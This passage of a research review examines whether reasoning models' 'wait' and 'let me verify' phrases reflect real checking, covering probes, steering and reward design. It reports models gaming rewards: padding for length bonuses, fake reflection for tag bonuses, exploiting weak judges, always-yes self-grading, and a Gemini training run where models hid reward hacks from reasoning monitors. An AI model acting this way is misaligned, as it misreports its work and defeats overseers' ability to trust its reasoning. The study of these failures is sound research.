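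In one MMLU question about what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe gives one option a probability of over 90% from the first step. R1 still writes that it needs to recall the term and goes through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence doesn't change. Smaller models seem to need more of their reasoning to reach an answer. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the probe's accuracy on MMLU started near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the trace.

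The monitor's instructions account for some of the gap on easy questions. The monitor was told not to solve the question and to reply "N/A" when in doubt, so it was bound to score badly before the text pointed to an option. Someone who knew the subject could often have guessed R1's answer from the question alone. The gap therefore shows only that the text had not yet indicated an answer, not that the model was concealing one.

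Still, much of the later text made little difference to the answer. When the researchers stopped R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence and used the probe's prediction as the answer, they saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy.

### Do reconsiderations come with changes of mind?

The monitor also labeled "inflection points" in the traces, which are steps where the model backtracks, has a sudden realization or reconsiders earlier reasoning. If such steps were only a habit of style, they should be equally common in confident and uncertain traces.

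Boppana and colleagues counted a trace as highly confident if the probe stayed at 90% or above throughout. This was true of 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces and 124 of gpt-oss-120b's 514. The table gives inflection points per step, where a step is a paragraph.

| Type | R1, highly confident | R1, other traces | gpt-oss-120b, highly confident | gpt-oss-120b, other traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
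| Realization | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| All | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

This is good evidence that the phrases aren't purely decorative. But a rate about twice as high doesn't support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts of belief. R1's overall rate was 0.038 inflection points per step, which implies that about 28% of its steps were in highly confident traces and that those traces contained roughly 15% of its inflection points. The same calculation gives about 10% for gpt-oss-120b.

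The other traces didn't necessarily contain a large shift either. A trace that rose steadily from 85% to 99% would belong to that group. The comparison is also between different questions, so differences in difficulty could explain some of the gap.

A stricter test is whether the shift and the phrase occur close together. The researchers defined a shift as a 20% change in the probability of the leading answer from one step to the next, and looked for inflection points within ten steps. For R1 on MMLU, a reconsideration was about twice as likely after a shift as in stretches without one, but this pattern did not hold on GPQA Diamond. On both sets of questions, a shift was not much more likely after an inflection point. For gpt-oss-120b, the phrases seemed to come before the shifts. Changing the ten-step window or the 20% threshold altered the results substantially, and the researchers conclude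 that the timing of the phrases and the shifts has no simple relationship.

The order matters because a "wait" that comes before a shift may help cause it, while one that comes after may reflect a change that has already happened. Individual traces can look convincing, but one trace can't show how often a correction in the text coincides with a change in the probe's output. In a question about printing part of a tuple in Python 3, R1 first favors the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer reaches 90%. At step 38, R1 compares the two versions and corrects itself, and the probe's output changes at around the same time.

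Even a close match in time would be hard to interpret. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that a probe may detect what the model is about to write rather than what it will conclude. Such a probe would move toward D just before the model wrote "wait, maybe it's D", even if the model finally answered something else. The objection is weaker for easy questions, where the probe identified the answer long before the text did and forced answering gave similar results.

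### Uncertainty in the wording

A model's token probabilities give another measure of uncertainty that doesn't require a probe. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Aha Moments*, compared four models distilled from R1 with ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same sizes. They used two kinds of puzzle with adjustable difficulty: Countdown, and "knights and knaves", in which the solver has to work out who is lying.

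Yang and colleagues averaged the token probabilities in each sentence and found that reflective sentences tended to have low averages. In knights and knaves puzzles with three characters, the smallest distilled model's least likely sentence was "Hmm.", with an average of 0.05, compared with 0.53 for the least likely sentence from its instruction-tuned counterpart. As Countdown puzzles got harder, the distilled models' average probability fell, which the researchers interpret as the models adjusting their uncertainty to the difficulty. But it rose on harder knights and knaves puzzles, perhaps because the models kept restating the clues, and copied text is easy to predict.

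That second result shows the weakness of the measure. A sentence can be improbable because the model's probability is spread across different mathematical steps or across different wordings of the same step. "Hmm", "okay" and "wait" are often interchangeable, so each can have a low probability even when the next calculation is certain.

Yang and colleagues also found that the distilled models were less prone to some kinds of "reasoning collapse", where a response degenerates before reaching an answer. These models very rarely switched between languages or circled through the same line of reasoning. However, they repeated themselves word for word more often on easy puzzles, and less often only on the hardest ones. The researchers credit the aha moment with helping the models to finish. But the two groups of models were trained very differently, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect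 of reflection from the other effects of distillation.

### Turning reflection up and down

Researchers can get better evidence about cause and effect by changing the activations, a method called steering. Zhao and colleagues did this with checks that a model had ignored. To control reflection, researchers average the activations just before "wait" and subtract the average at similar points without it. They then add a multiple of the resulting direction, v, to the activations while the model writes a new response.

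*From Emergence to Control* used a version that depends on how much of the direction is already present:

h′ = h + α v ⟨h, v⟩

Here h is the activation at one layer, ⟨h, v⟩ measures its overlap with v, and α sets the strength. A positive α amplifies the direction and a negative one suppresses it. For a fair comparison, the researchers matched the tokens in the two groups, so they compared a full stop before "wait" with a full stop that had no reflection in the next 100 tokens.

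The researchers first needed more examples of base models reflecting. Qwen2.5-1.5B reflected in only 0.6% of its responses to MATH questions. When they gave it a distilled model's reasoning, cut off just before that model wrote "wait", it reflected 18.6% of the time. The table shows how steering then affected accuracy and average length.

| Model and test | Normal | Reflection amplified | Reflection suppressed |
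|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 7B, MATH500 | 92.7% (3,585 tokens) | 93.5% (8,959) | 91.2% (2,439) |
| R1-distilled 7B, AIME 2024 | 55.8% (4,558) | 58.2% (5,684) | 52.9% (3,319) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 44.8% (1,294) | 56.8% (2,671) | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 44.0% (1,613) | 57.7% (2,887) | not reported |

The distilled model, which already reflected a lot, gained less than a point on MATH500 from writing two and a half times as much. The two models without reasoning training gained 12 to 14 points. Appending "wait" to make Qwen2.5-7B continue raised its score only to 46.0%, even though it wrote more than it did under steering. Steering therefore has an effect that appending the word does not. That effect may not be error correction, because a model that works more slowly and carefully from the start would also score higher.

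A different experiment had nearly the opposite result. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) broke down the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1 into 32,768 features and found the ones that most raised or lowered the probability of "wait". They amplified four of these features, one at a time, during the first 100 tokens of responses to 100 MATH problems. Amplifying one that promotes "wait" cut accuracy from 81% to 61% and made the typical response 45% longer. Amplifying each of the other three, which suppress "wait", left accuracy between 79% and 84%.

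Strong steering can disrupt a model, and amplifying some of the "wait" features made this one just repeat "wait", so the loss may come from damage rather than too much reflection. A more informative result is that several features that suppress "wait" led the model to start again from an earlier step or express uncertainty, so the word and the behavior are partly separate inside this model.

### What the base model already contains

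In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the same distilled model with the Llama base model it came from. They ran both models on the distilled model's traces and computed a direction from each model's activations about 8 to 13 tokens before the distilled model backtracked. The two directions were similar (cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means identical).

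Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. Adding either direction to the base model had no such effect. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something relevant, perhaps a more abstract concept than backtracking, and that later training connects it to backtracking itself. The direction doesn't directly raise the probability of "wait", which supports their view that it represents more than the word.

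But they counted only "wait" and "hmm" and didn't measure accuracy. The count would miss a base model's reflection if it used other words, such as the "reconsider" that Qwen2.5 wrote in *From Emergence to Control*. The count also became less reliable as steering got stronger. GPT-4o classified 63% of the passages containing a keyword as backtracking without steering, but only 48% at the highest strength, so some of the added "wait"s probably didn't mark backtracking. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) also raised and lowered both backtracking and expressed uncertainty, using directions from R1-distilled models.

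In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested whether base models lack reasoning skills or only fail to use them at the right time. They built hybrids of base and reasoning models. They first sorted a reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories by its activations, then trained a steering direction in the base model for each category. The base model wrote the solution while the reasoning model processed the same text. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which steering direction to add.

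For four models with R1-Zero-like training, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the difference in accuracy between the base model and the reasoning model. For the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, steering raised the base model's score on MATH500 from 61.1% to 81.8%, while the trained model scored 95.8%. The researchers steered only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. The hybrids recovered 20% to 28% of the difference when the category was chosen at random, and did worse than the base model when the directions were random.

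Steering worked much less well for models distilled from R1. The paper reports an average recovery of 11% for them, but that matches the average with QwQ-32B included, and the four distilled models alone average about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation adds or changes the skills themselves. They acknowledge that their directions may have failed to capture what the distilled models learned. The categories cover every kind of reasoning, including plain calculation, so the 76% doesn't measure how much of a model's checking was there before training.

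### Why real doubt may not fix the error

Suppose a model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. It finds 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and answers 53. The right answer is 47, because the model counted the six multiples of 15 twice. If its confidence is low and it writes "wait, let me double-check", the doubt is justified. But if it then only repeats the two divisions, it will find them correct and confirm 53, because doubting the answer doesn't show it where the error is or give it a better method.

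This would explain how "wait" can be associated with uncertainty even though models leave most of their wrong answers on hard problems unchanged. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured how likely a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 was to begin a new paragraph with "Wait". The average probability was 25.8% in traces that ended in a wrong answer and 15.4% in traces that ended in a right one. The pattern was reversed for "Therefore", at 1.6% and 4.1% respectively.

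A paragraph that begins with "Wait" is a real but weak sign that the trace is wrong. If 20% of a model's traces are wrong, and a randomly chosen paragraph begins with "Wait", the chance that its trace is wrong rises to about 29%.

Hwang and colleagues also tracked the probability of the correct answer through each trace. When the model succeeded, this probability usually made one sudden jump. They call a "wait" before the jump a "rethink" and one after it a "recall", since by then the model is mostly going over a solution it has already found. They compared the distilled model, trained on about 800,000 examples, with s1.1-32B, which had the same base model but was trained on only about 1,000 of R1's traces. Before the jump, s1.1 produced "wait" about 1.5 times as often. But a "wait" from the distilled model was about four times as likely to be followed soon after by a rise of more than 80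 percentage points in the probability of the correct answer.

A small number of examples can teach a model to express doubt frequently without teaching it to resolve that doubt equally well. The researchers say the comparison is only correlational. A stronger model would be more likely to make progress after any word. The labels also depend on where the jump occurred, so they can't show that a "rethink" caused it.

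A trace in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) contains both a useful "Wait" and an unproductive one. The problem defines an unfamiliar operation on fractions, and the model misreads the definition. After its first "Wait", it returns to the original wording and catches the mistake. After its twelfth, it rechecks a step it has already confirmed and generates about 700 tokens of fruitless exploration.

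Kim and colleagues argue that writing uncertainty down helps because later steps can act on it, whereas uncertainty that stays internal is "informationally inert". The first claim is plausible and fits their finding that added cues can fix some failed attempts. The second is too strong, because a model uses its earlier activations as well as the words it has written. Either way, a written doubt only gives the model a chance to correct an error.

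### What a reader of traces can conclude

Developers and safety researchers read reasoning traces, often with the help of another model, to look for errors and bad intentions. A "wait" in a trace is modest evidence that the model was uncertain during that response, but poor evidence that it found a mistake. The "that's correct" that often follows is little evidence of whether there was one. If a trace hasn't stated a conclusion, that is also poor evidence that the model is undecided, at least on easy questions. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) warns that traces may not report the computation that determined the answer, even when they are longer or more polished.

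Boppana and colleagues suggest that probes could cover some of these cases, but probes need testing on each new kind of question. Their MMLU probe averaged 68% accuracy on R1's GPQA Diamond traces and only 51% on gpt-oss-120b's, where it was also overconfident. Using a probe also requires access to the model's activations.

Users of many commercial models can't read the original trace. When Anthropic introduced extended thinking for its Claude models, it showed the raw reasoning, partly to help people understand and check the answers. With the Claude 4 models, it began returning a summary, which it says preserves the key ideas and helps prevent misuse. Its current documentation says that the visible text is never the raw chain of thought. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* says that for Claude Mythos Preview, even the summary is left out unless the developer asks for it.

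A summary can leave out a "wait" that the model wrote, or turn ten rounds of rechecking into "I verified the result". Counting reflection markers in summaries therefore reveals little about how often a model rechecked its work, and readers can't see from the full text whether a reported check found anything.

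## What happens when a model is rewarded for looking careful?

Rewarding a model for careful-sounding text can train it to write more of that text, whether or not its checks work. When researchers rewarded length, a model filled its reasoning with repetition. When the same team rewarded only right answers and a correctly tagged reasoning section, the model wrote one generic sentence in that section. Neither experiment rewarded phrases such as "let me verify", so it is still a prediction that doing so would produce empty verification.

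With an outcome reward alone, a reflective phrase earns credit only if the final answer is right. Some developers add a reward based on features of the text itself, such as its length, the presence of a reflection section, or another model's rating of its thoroughness.

### Why the phrase is cheaper than the check

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly. A right answer earns a reward of 1, and any response containing "let me verify" earns an extra 0.2. A real check corrects 10% of wrong answers and makes 1% of right answers wrong, close to the rates in *REIN*.

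| What the model does | Extra tokens | Chance of a right answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without checking | 0 | 60% | 0.600 |
| Writes "let me verify" and repeats its answer | 10 | 60% | 0.800 |
| Checks without using the phrase | 300 | 63.4% | 0.634 |
| Checks and uses the phrase | 310 | 63.4% | 0.834 |

Responses with both the phrase and a real check get the highest reward on average, so checking still helps the model. But the phrase adds 0.2 to the reward and takes ten tokens, while the check adds 0.034 and takes three hundred. The check's smaller benefit is also much harder to detect during training, because rewards vary a lot depending on whether each answer is right or wrong. It would take roughly 1,700 responses of each kind for a difference of 0.034 to reach two standard errors, but only about 50 for a difference of 0.2.

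GRPO can make the imbalance worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which magnifies a small reward when the responses' rewards are otherwise equal. If four responses to a question are all wrong and only one contains the phrase, that response gets the same advantage it would get for being the only correct one.

Questions where the responses are all right or all wrong are common. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025) tracked them in *VL-Rethinker* while training a 72-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. At first, about 40% of the training examples had a nonzero advantage, and this fell below 20% as training went on. They used no phrase bonus, but in a run like theirs, such a bonus could have determined what the model learned from most of the questions. Once every response contained the phrase, the bonus would cancel out within each group, and nothing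 would make the phrase less frequent again.

The bonus also needs a detector, and a crude detector makes the bonus even easier to earn. *SFT or RL?* (2025) identifies aha moments by searching responses for any of eight strings, including "wait", "check" and "again". "The chair is against the wall" would pass, because "against" contains "again". The project used the list to filter responses rather than to reward them, but if the list were used for rewards, a model could earn the bonus without checking anything.

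### A bonus for the reflection section

In *SRPO*, Wan, Dou and colleagues (2025) included a bonus of this kind when training vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The model writes a first solution, a reflection between special tags, and a second solution. Using the tags correctly earns 0.25 points, whatever the reflection contains. A correct first solution earns 0.5, and a further reward depends on how the second solution compares with the first. The table leaves out 0.5 points for overall format and a separate reward for length.

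| First solution | Second solution | First-solution reward | Tag bonus | Reward for the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

When the first solution is right, an empty reflection followed by the same answer earns the maximum of 1. A real check earns no more than that, and the total falls to 0.5 if the check leads the model to a wrong answer. When the first solution is wrong, an empty reflection still earns 0.25, while a successful correction earns 0.75. The reward therefore favors real checking only on questions where the model starts out wrong and can recover. At least it doesn't encourage the model to make a mistake on purpose and then correct it, since that earns less than being right from the start.

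The length reward is highest at a target length:

f(L) = ( exp( −|L − T| / (M − T) ) )²

L is the length of the whole response, T is the target and M is the maximum. The value is 1 at the target and about 0.14 at the maximum, so it discourages very long responses. But adding any text to a response shorter than the target can raise its reward, regardless of content.

Wan and colleagues warn that models may exploit reflection by making it longer or more complex without improving the answer. They present this as a risk and do not report observing it. They argue that their design discourages empty reflection because it rewards reflection only when it is useful. That is true of the reward for the change, but the tag bonus rewards reflection just for being present.

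The reported accuracy is higher than with GRPO on several visual reasoning benchmarks. However, that result also reflects earlier fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, in which a larger model wrote the reflections, guided by the correct answers. About 70% of the first attempts in those examples contained errors, so the model being trained had plenty of real corrections to imitate. We therefore can't tell from the improvement what the model learned from the tag bonus.

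### Forcing a second look

*VL-Rethinker* encourages reflection without rewarding it directly, since it uses only an outcome reward. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with this reward did not consistently teach their vision-language models to correct themselves, in contrast to reports about text-only models. So during training they appended a trigger to some finished responses, prompting the model to verify, correct or question what it had written, and let it continue. For each question, they kept at most two continuations that ended in a right answer and trained the model to imitate them.

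This filter excludes checks that leave the answer wrong, but it can let through checks that merely repeat an answer that was already right. These can become training examples, so the method could teach performative checking even though its reward depends only on correctness.

The 7-billion-parameter model nevertheless improved on all five benchmarks in the comparison.

| Benchmark | Without forced rethinking | With forced rethinking |
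|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 29.8% | 32.3% |
| MathVista | 72.4% | 74.9% |
| MathVerse | 53.2% | 54.2% |
| MMMU-Pro | 40.9% | 41.7% |
| EMMA | 29.5% | 29.7% |

The average gain is 1.4 percentage points. Some of it may come from the extra training on right answers rather than from rethinking. Training the model to imitate the same number of right answers without a trigger would have tested this.

Wang and colleagues also forced the model trained without rethinking to take a second look at every question. This raised its MathVision score by 2.49% in relative terms, compared with 8.46% for the model trained to rethink. The forced second look sometimes turned right answers into wrong ones. The model trained to rethink rethought only some questions, and the share varied considerably between benchmarks. The researchers interpret this as the model learning when rethinking is needed. The variation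 fits that interpretation, but it could also come from differences in wording between the benchmarks' questions.

### Paying for length

The clearest observed failure comes from a reward for length. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, a small vision-language model already trained to follow instructions, on questions about where objects are in an image. The model received 1 point for a right answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer between the correct tags.

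The model satisfied the second condition with very little reasoning. In one example, it had to decide whether a box or a desk was closer to the camera. Between the tags, it wrote that it would measure each object's distance from the camera, but it gave no measurements and answered "box". Accuracy on CV-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning and counting, still rose from 55.6% to 66.0%. It also rose by about ten points when the researchers froze the language part of the model and trained the image-processing part, so the improvement didn't depend on the written reasoning getting better.

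This is an observed case of performative reasoning, although the model wrote that it was taking a measurement rather than doing a check. The format reward didn't specifically require such a sentence, but it gave the model no incentive to write anything better.

Zhou and colleagues added 0.001 points to the reward for every additional token, hoping for more substantial reasoning, so 1,000 extra tokens were worth as much as a right answer. The responses grew much longer, but accuracy stayed roughly flat. When asked where a giraffe was relative to a person, the model placed the giraffe in the foreground, then listed positions that neither of them occupied, saying the giraffe was not above the person, not below the person, and so on until the response hit the token limit.

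A phrase bonus loses its effect once every response contains the phrase, but a length bonus keeps favoring the longest response in a group until the responses reach the length limit. The model here repeated itself rather than writing a series of fake checks, because any other words earned as much as "let me verify".

Zhou and colleagues had more success when they trained the base version of the model without a length bonus. Its responses grew longer during training, and its accuracy rose from 31.4% to 59.5%. In one response, the model reached a conclusion about a bed and a doorway, then wrote "But wait! I can think of something else." They consider this a multimodal aha moment, but the printed excerpt ends there, so it passes the marker test without showing whether the model corrected an error.

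Despite its more reflective style, the base model also finished below the instruction-tuned model, which reached 66.0% with one-line reasoning. The comparison is uneven because the instruction-tuned model started 24 points higher. The later conference version, *VisualThinker*, reports 70.6% after adding a small amount of cold-start data.

### When the reward comes from a judge

For tasks without a single checkable answer, developers often have a language model score the response. It may work through a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight for each:

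R = Σ wₖ gₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge considers it satisfied and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric gives 8 points for the right conclusion and 2 for verifying it. A response that claims to have verified its conclusion earns 2 of the 10 points, or 0.2, for that claim if the judge accepts it. This equals the phrase bonus in the first table.

Models acting as judges seem to favor this style. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a "superficial reflection bias", in which phrases that imitate reasoning, such as "wait, let me think", influence their verdicts. People may favor it too, since DeepSeek chose a reflective voice for R1 partly because users find it engaging. A reward model trained on human ratings could learn the same preference. Neither finding shows that a model has learned to exploit it.

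Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show how a model can exploit a judge's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b scoring its responses against rubrics. They had three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, score the same responses. Every 25 training steps, they calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit was rejected by all three.

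| Judge during training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the new credit the model was gaining was undeserved. Its score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200, and a quarter of the improvement was gone by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the last checkpoint.

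In about 35% of the wrongly credited cases, the judge treated something absent or unstated as if it were in the response. Such a judge would probably also accept "I have verified this" from a response that contains no verification. GPT-4o-mini is also the model that Liu and colleagues used to detect reflection, and it sometimes mistook an ordinary search for self-reflection. If its labels had been used as a reward, they would have reinforced those false positives.

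A more accurate judge doesn't solve the problem if the rubric leaves out something important. Even with the stronger judge, evaluators using the rubric preferred the trained model, while evaluators without one preferred the model from before training. The trained model improved mostly on completeness and on criteria that a response can meet by including something, but its factual correctness, conciseness and relevance declined. "Verifies the answer" could easily become such a criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this, so their results make performative checking under rubric rewards more plausible but don't show that it happens.

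### Penalizing what the model admits

Google has described a case where training discouraged certain words instead of encouraging them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task as intended.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main passage. The figures come from a small training run that was not part of any production model, so they don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

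Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and their number grew by 26%, in line with those features. Silent hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while hacks the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop in vocabulary would therefore have come from the model saying less about each hack, or using other words, rather than from staying silent about more of them. Anyone relying on the word count would have seen a large improvement while the behavior got worse.

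Google compared this with a similar run in which the training process that had penalized the reasoning no longer had access to it. In that run, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that pressure on the written reasoning caused the drop, though it comes from comparing two runs. Google cites the result as a reason for not penalizing what its models write in their reasoning.

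The run shows that a training signal applied to reasoning can change the words without improving the behavior they describe. Rewarding a model for writing "let me verify" could likewise make it mention checking more often without doing more of it. But hiding a shortcut is different from claiming a check that never happened, and Google's figures measure only the hiding of shortcuts.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes accidents at Anthropic similar to Google's and warns that they can mislead developers about how their models behave. It also points out that if developers use the affected models' reasoning to start training later models, the later models could learn to leave things out too.

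## Can a model be rewarded for checking that works?

Rewards can improve a model's checking if they depend on what the check achieves rather than on how it sounds. When Google DeepMind trained a model this way in 2024, the share of right answers that it changed to wrong ones on a second attempt fell from 30% to about 2%. But a model that grades itself can raise its reward by approving all its answers, and a bonus for improving an answer can encourage a model to get its first answer wrong on purpose and then fix it.

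### Rewarding a correct verdict

The most direct approach is to ask a model whether its own answer is right and reward it for a correct verdict. A team led by Tencent did this with a method called RISE, which it designed as a remedy for superficial self-reflection. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, describe the training loop:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each problem. A program gives 1 point for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one, and −1 if the answer isn't in the required box.
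2. The model then sees some of these solutions again, along with the scoring rules. It writes a short critique of each one and predicts its score.
3. The program compares the prediction with the real score. A correct prediction earns 1 point, an incorrect one −0.5, and one outside the box −1.
4. PPO updates the model on the solutions and the verdicts together.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 base models of three sizes on 8,523 of the harder MATH problems. For comparison, they trained the same models without the verdicts. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks. The last column is 100% minus the accuracy of RISE's solutions, which is roughly what RISE would score by calling every answer wrong.

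| Model size | Solutions right, ordinary training | Solutions right, RISE | Verdicts right, ordinary training | Verdicts right, RISE | Verdicts right if always "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 24.0% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 74.5% | 75.6% |
| 3B | 32.5% | 33.5% | 35.8% | 74.3% | 66.5% |
| 7B | 41.7% | 42.9% | 46.6% | 69.2% | 57.1% |

With ordinary training, each model's verdicts were right only slightly more often than its solutions, as we would expect if it approved nearly everything it wrote. RISE's verdicts were much more accurate, but these models got most of the problems wrong, so a model could become much more accurate just by rejecting answers instead of approving them. The smallest RISE model's verdicts were no more accurate than those of a model that rejects every answer.

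The larger models learned more than that, though not on every benchmark. On MATH500, the 7-billion-parameter model's verdicts were right 83.8% of the time, compared with 74.8% for approving everything. On AIME 2024, they were right 75.0% of the time, but rejecting everything would have been right 87.5% of the time.

When a model is usually right, rewarding it for correct verdicts on its own answers can favor approving everything over checking that catches errors. Suppose it answers 80% of questions correctly. If it approves every answer, 80% of its verdicts are right, but it catches no errors. If it instead catches half of its errors but also rejects 15% of its right answers, only 78% of its verdicts are right (0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 50%), so it earns less reward.

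RISE also raised the accuracy of the solutions, but only by 0.4 to 1.2 points. The paper argues that the models learned to check better while solving. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of responses containing a word such as "verify" or "recheck" rose from 5.5% to 6.5%, and the average accuracy of those responses rose from 26.7% to 33.2%. Nearly all of the increase in their accuracy comes from the AMC competition problems, where it rose from 8.7% to 38.5%. Those percentages fit 2 right answers out of 23 and 10 out of 26, which is very little data.

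The paper's example has a similar weakness. The task is to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The ordinary model proposes 222, checks that it is divisible by 2 and by 3, and wrongly concludes that it is divisible by 30. The RISE model correctly proposes 2220 and checks that it is divisible by 10 and by 3. RISE's check is better because it would have rejected 222. But RISE's answer was already right before the check, so the example doesn't show a correction.

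The verdicts were more useful outside the solution. When the researchers took four answers to each question and used the model's verdicts to weight a majority vote, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 1.9 points over an ordinary vote, while the 3-billion-parameter model gained only 0.2.

The source of the practice answers also mattered, because learning to judge another model's answers did not fully prepare a model to judge its own. When the researchers replaced the model's current answers with a fixed set from a model that had finished ordinary training, the new model solved problems about as well but judged its own answers much less accurately.

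### Making the verdict decide what happens next

In RISE, the model judges its solution only after finishing it, so the verdict can't change the answer. *S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead trained models to alternate between solving and verifying. The model tries again if it judges its solution incorrect and stops if it judges it correct, so a model that always approved its work would stop after one attempt.

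The researchers first fine-tuned three models on roughly 3,000 to 4,600 examples each, with up to four attempts per example. The failed attempts came from the model's own output, and harder problems included more of them. Training skipped the text of the failed solutions so that the model would learn to recognize mistakes without learning to repeat them.

They then compared two kinds of reward. An outcome reward gave +1 if the last solution was right and −1 if it was wrong. A process reward scored every step:

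- a solution earned +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong
- a verdict earned +1 if it matched the truth and −1 if it did not

Ma and colleagues point out that a model can get high verdict accuracy by approving every answer when most answers are right, so they also report verdicts on right and wrong answers separately. The separate results changed their view of which kind of check to teach: solving the problem again and comparing answers, or examining the answer without solving the problem again. The table covers verdicts on first answers to the MATH500 problems.

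| Model | Solving again: right answers approved | Solving again: wrong answers rejected | Without solving again: right answers approved | Without solving again: wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.3% | 67.0% | 77.3% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 90.2% | 67.4% | 76.2% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 91.2% | 56.7% | 82.8% | 68.0% |

For all three models, checking an answer by solving the problem again was more accurate overall than checking it without re-solving, but it missed more errors. The researchers suspect that a model's earlier solution influences its second attempt too much, which fits the many cases where a model writes "wait" and repeats the same algebra. They trained on checks that don't solve the problem again.

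With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fine-tuning alone brought accuracy on MATH500 to 81.6%. Accuracy reached 83.4% with the process reward and 84.4% with the outcome reward. With either reward, the model corrected more of its wrong first answers and changed fewer right ones to wrong ones. The process reward improved the overall accuracy of the model's verdicts more, while the outcome reward more consistently improved its ability to catch errors.

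Rewarding correct verdicts did not clearly work better than rewarding correct final answers. This makes sense when the verdict decides whether the model tries again, because a model that misses an error already loses the outcome reward, and a correct verdict that changes nothing earns no extra credit.

### When the model's own verdict is the reward

In RISE and S²R, a program has the correct answer and can penalize the model for approving a wrong one. Many tasks have no such program. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the model's verdict on its own work becomes the reward.

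The task was to follow instructions, such as a request to write exactly three bullet points about Paris without using the word "travel". Another model turns each request into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, which the model in training answers about its own response. In the simplest version, the reward is the share of "yes" answers, which is an equally weighted rubric score that the model gives itself.

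The model can raise this reward by writing better responses or by saying "yes" more often. Both involve changing the same network, and the reward doesn't favor writing better responses. At the extreme, the model says "yes" to every response, so every response gets the full reward and the model has nothing left to learn from. The paper calls this always-yes collapse.

The researchers trained Cohere's Command R7B this way and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Its score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 training steps. The researchers describe the fall as consistent with always-yes collapse. A frozen copy of the starting model was not a useful judge either, but the model trained with it still scored 73.8% after 200 steps. This suggests the harm came from letting the judge change along with the model it was judging, though the two runs differed in length.

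To prevent the collapse, Dash and colleagues made four changes:

- The model judges each checklist item several times, and the item passes only if at least 75% of the votes are "yes".
- The model also trains as a judge on examples with known labels.
- It trains on its own recent responses too, using its own votes as labels when they clearly favor one side.
- A penalty discourages "yes" votes on responses that fail at least one item.

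The combined objective is

J = J_gen + λ_v J_ver − λ_p J_part

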